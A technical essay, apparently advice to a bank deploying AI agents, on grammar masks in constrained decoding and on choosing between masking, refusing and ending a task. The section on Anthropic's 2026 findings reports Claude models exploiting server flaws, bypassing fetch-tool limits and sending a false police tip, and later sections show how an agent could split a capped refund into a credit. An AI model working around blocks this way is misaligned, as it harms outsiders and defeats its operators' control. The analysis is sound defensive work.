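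In general, let *p(t)* be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *v(t)* be the chance that the model would complete a valid output after it without a mask. The correct share for *t* is:

*p(t)* · *v(t)* / Σ *p(s)* · *v(s)*

The sum runs over all the tokens *s* that could come next. Masking uses *p(t)* alone for every token whose *v(t)* is above zero.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) traces the problem to the way masking commits to a prefix even when its most probable continuations are errors. This makes some improbable outputs much more common. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims to restore the correct proportions of outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as preserving the ratios between valid outputs, so if the model is three times as likely to write one valid output as another, it should still be three times as likely under the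 constraint.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Park's group. The model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so 00000 should appear 1/17 of the time. With masking it appears half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the other four to be 0.

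### When the mask itself makes the substitution

The bank's grammar for gpt-oss has this problem. In the blocked Python call, the model had already written "analysis to=", and the mask then raised the probability of "browser" from 6% to 100%. The model could have chosen to write more reasoning instead of starting a call, but only two steps earlier. Suppose it gave the call a probability of 0.8 at that point and more reasoning 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that the reasoning message is always valid.

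| Choice | Model's probability | Chance of staying valid without a mask | Correct share | Share with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a tool call | 0.8 | 6% | 19% | 80% |
| Write more reasoning | 0.2 | 100% | 81% | 20% |

Under grammar-aligned decoding, the model would usually go on reasoning. Under the mask, it searches the web in 80 of 100 cases. In about 75 of the 100, it would otherwise have called something else, usually Python. Banning a fairly safe local tool could therefore send data to a less safe one. For example, if the Python call would have averaged a column of salaries, some of those salaries could end up in the search query.

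The bank can avoid this by leaving the Python call out of the mask and refusing it in code. The model then receives an error that explains the refusal and can choose its next step from all its options.

### How large can the distortion be?

An operator can put an upper limit on the distortion by letting the model write freely and measuring ε, the share of outputs that break the grammar. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by a number no greater than one, so it never makes a valid output less likely, and neither does discarding invalid outputs. The two methods therefore agree on at least 1 − ε of the probability and differ on at most ε.

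| Case | Outputs that would be valid anyway | Most that masking can distort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 test of complex schemas, with the newer model | 93% | 7% |
| The five-digit strings | 53% | 47% |
| Tokens A and B | 10% | 90% |

In the five-digit example, the actual distortion is 1/2 − 1/17, or 44%, close to the maximum.

A format constraint on a capable model usually belongs near the top of this table, because the model would have written valid JSON anyway. If a model often tries to make a forbidden call, the ban on that call belongs near the bottom. Studies that find format constraints harmless are therefore weak evidence that bans are harmless.

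#### Correcting the distortion

The bank could get exactly the right shares by generating whole outputs without a mask until one is valid. In the example with A and B, this would take about ten attempts on average, with a 35% chance that none of the first ten outputs is valid.

Other methods adjust the probabilities while the model generates, but many must sample repeatedly for every request. Özgü and colleagues trained a small program, SHIM, to estimate *v(t)* from the grammar's current state and the next candidate token. For each grammar, they collected 1,000 outputs the model wrote without a mask and recorded which were valid. SHIM raises or lowers only the scores of the allowed tokens, so the mask's guarantee still holds.

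They tested SHIM on grammars for logical formulas and on database queries, and measured how far each method's outputs were from the correct distribution. On average, the full version came roughly four to five times closer than plain masking. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp, an existing resampling method, ran up to 20 times slower than masking. However, a closer match means only that the output resembles what the model would have written. If the model assigns the highest probability to a valid but wrong answer, SHIM makes that answer more likely.

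*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself while the mask is on, rewarding it for good complete outputs. Both methods need access to the decoding loop or the weights, so an operator that uses a hosted model can't add them.

### Do format constraints make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, though a fixed format sometimes helped with classification. The same year .txt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison had used poor and unequal prompts. It reran the reasoning tasks with better prompts and found that structured answers did at least as well as free-form ones.

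The order of the fields explains part of the disagreement. If the model writes the "answer" field before the "reason" field, it must answer before doing any visible reasoning. This matters less for current reasoning models, which usually reason in free text before the grammar starts constraining their output. The bank should still put any explanation field before the decision it explains.

Models often write several characters as one token, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that a grammar can also significantly lower accuracy by forcing them to split those characters differently. The effect depends on the software that applies the format, so two engines can give answers of different quality from the same schema.

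*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines when constraints help by comparing three sets of programs: those the model tends to write, those that would solve the task, and those the constraint permits. When the constraint fits the task, a small model, Gemma-2-2B, gains more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. This makes sense because a larger model makes fewer of the mistakes that a constraint prevents. The bank needs to know whether the permitted calls are enough to do the job. A schema that requires a UK company number would suit most of its suppliers, but would leave the model with no correct call for a foreign supplier.

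#### Banning calls while the tools stay in the prompt

NVIDIA warns of awkward answers from Dynamo when an operator bans tool calls for one turn but keeps the tool descriptions in the prompt. The model then receives instructions for tools it can't call.

The ban adds little protection in this case. Even without the mask, Dynamo returns no structured tool calls when the request sets `tool_choice` to `"none"`, although text resembling a call may appear in the answer. NVIDIA gives no figures for the loss in quality and says it depends on the model and workload. The bank should let Dynamo remove the descriptions, as it does by default, unless its own tests show that reusing cached work saves a lot of money without making the answers worse.

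### What Anthropic found in October 2026

The best public evidence of models pursuing the same goal another way is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes Claude models using software flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in their own fetch tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic calls most of this behavior persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task as given.

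박정환 points out in a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), that the tasks Anthropic describes in detail were ordinary, such as web research, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic's partial explanation is that reinforcement learning (training by reward) sometimes rewards a model for finding a loophole. The model can then apply the same habit to other tasks. It may therefore treat a block like any other obstacle to finishing its task.

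Some of the cases were simple mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. A test site that couldn't send real forms would have prevented that, unlike a better refusal message.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often a bank's assistant would do something similar. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Twenty workarounds would be 1% of 2,000 blocked runs but 50% of 40. Anthropic was also searching for unintended actions on real websites. A model that met a restriction and stopped wouldn't appear among the cases, so "most cases" can't mean "most blocked calls".

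Evaluations also help reveal rare behavior, because Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times. But a busy operator also runs enough tasks for rare behavior to occur. If a model worked around a block in one task in 1,000, a company with 100,000 such tasks a month would have about 100 workarounds.

I think the cases are relevant beyond artificial tests. Some happened during Anthropic's own internal use, and the evaluations involved ordinary public websites. Many cases began with an unclear or impossible task, and Anthropic acknowledges that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. But Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and knows of no case that involved customer data. Search Engine Journal adds that the findings cover only Anthropic's models. Operators should therefore expect some workarounds, and will have to measure the rate themselves.

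Anthropic thinks clearer task instructions could have prevented some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the boundaries of the network. The bank should include these details in its prompts because doing so takes little effort, but a prompt can't enforce a limit. Anthropic also reports that its new protective software blocked every reported case in testing. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the software would block workarounds Anthropic hasn't found yet.

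### Limit the effect as well as the tool

In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions banned logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model sent the police a false tip, which their system marked as spam.

A model can often reach the same result through different actions. If the operator blocks one, a model that has learned to persist may try the others. To prevent the result, the operator therefore has to limit every action that would produce it.

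Suppose the bank's refund function refuses amounts over £500, but the assistant can also credit an account as an apology for poor service. If a customer demands £900, the assistant could refund £500 and credit the other £400, and each call would pass its own check. The bank needs a single limit on the total the assistant can give a customer across all functions, because a lower refund cap wouldn't stop it from splitting the payment.

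The bank can start from the results it wants to prevent, list the tools that could produce each one, and put the limit where they meet:

| Result to prevent | Tools that could produce it | A limit that covers them all |
|---|---|---|
| A customer receives too much money | Refunds, credits, fee waivers | A daily total in the payment system |
| An outsider learns a customer's name | Search, page fetching, email, remote tools | A model that never receives the name, or one check on all outgoing text |
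| A record changes without permission | Forms, database tools, browser actions | A read-only login |

Narrow limits are still worth having against accidents, even though nobody can list every possible action. If a cap stops 1,000 mistaken refunds a year and the model reaches the same result another way in 5% of cases, the bank has prevented 950 mistakes with a few lines of code.

Narrow limits help less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker will look for the gap. But they still make it harder to misuse the tool without being caught. If finding the gap takes five attempts and the bank's monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, the attacker's chance of getting through unnoticed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

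The reply fails when getting past the limit even once would do serious harm, or when a narrow limit pushes the model toward something worse, as the Python mask could. Reducing mistaken refunds by 95% is a good result, but letting even 5% of leaks through in a secret investigation is unacceptable. For the investigation, the bank should limit everything the research assistant can send out and use narrow checks as a second layer.

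### Choose between a mask, a refusal and ending the task

A mask suits calls that are never acceptable, provided that everything still allowed at that point is harmless. The `source` field in the bank's search function is a good example, since both permitted values lead to approved sites. A mask is a poor choice when an attempted call would be a useful warning, because the bank's log won't show the attempt.

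A refusal returned as a tool result suits calls that may be honest mistakes, or that need permission the model doesn't have. The message should give the model an acceptable way to finish, such as: "This search needs an employee's approval. Don't look for the same information another way. Complete the answer without it and list this check as not done." It shouldn't reveal exactly what triggered the refusal, in case a hostile page is influencing the model. The model may not follow the message, so the bank should test whether the message increases the share of honest, incomplete answers. The bank should also cap refusals per task, since each one gives the model another chance to try something else.

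Ending the task is a suitable response when an attempted call suggests that something has gone badly wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software for its own tests that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the software flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

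A rough calculation can help the bank choose between a refusal and ending the task. Let *q* be the chance that the model causes the same harm another way after a refusal, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of ending the task. Ending it is better when:

*q* · *H* > *C*

If a leak from the investigation would cost £10,000 and having an employee take over costs £5, the bank should end the task whenever *q* is above 0.05%. Even 3,000 clean trials couldn't show that *q* is that low. If the only problem is that a query is too long, *H* is close to zero and refusing the call is enough.

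*C* should also include false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 daily tasks and each false alarm takes an employee five minutes, the bank loses more than eight hours of work a day. The bank could end the task when a query contains Daniel Marsh's full name, but refuse just the query when it contains only "Marsh", which is also an ordinary word.

| Blocked call | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
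| A source that isn't on the list | Mask | Both remaining sources are acceptable |
| A query that is too long | Refusal | The model can shorten it |
| A ninth search | Refusal | The model can answer from what it has already found |
| A refund over £500 | Refusal, then an employee's decision | The customer may be entitled to it |
| A query with only the customer's surname | Refusal and an alert | It is often a false alarm |
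| A query with the customer's full name | End the task | One leak can't be undone |
| A query that appears to contain an encryption key | End the task | A hostile page may be directing the model |

After ending a task, the bank's code should cancel any calls still waiting and leave it to an employee to restart the task. An automatic retry gives the model another chance to find a way around the block. If it succeeds in 5% of runs, ten retries give it about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

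The employee also has to check whether an earlier call in the same task reached anyone outside the bank. The false tip in Philadelphia arrived on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said after the October disclosure that they now require AI companies to notify affected parties. Whether or not that duty extends to operators, the bank should keep enough of the record to identify whom it needs to tell.
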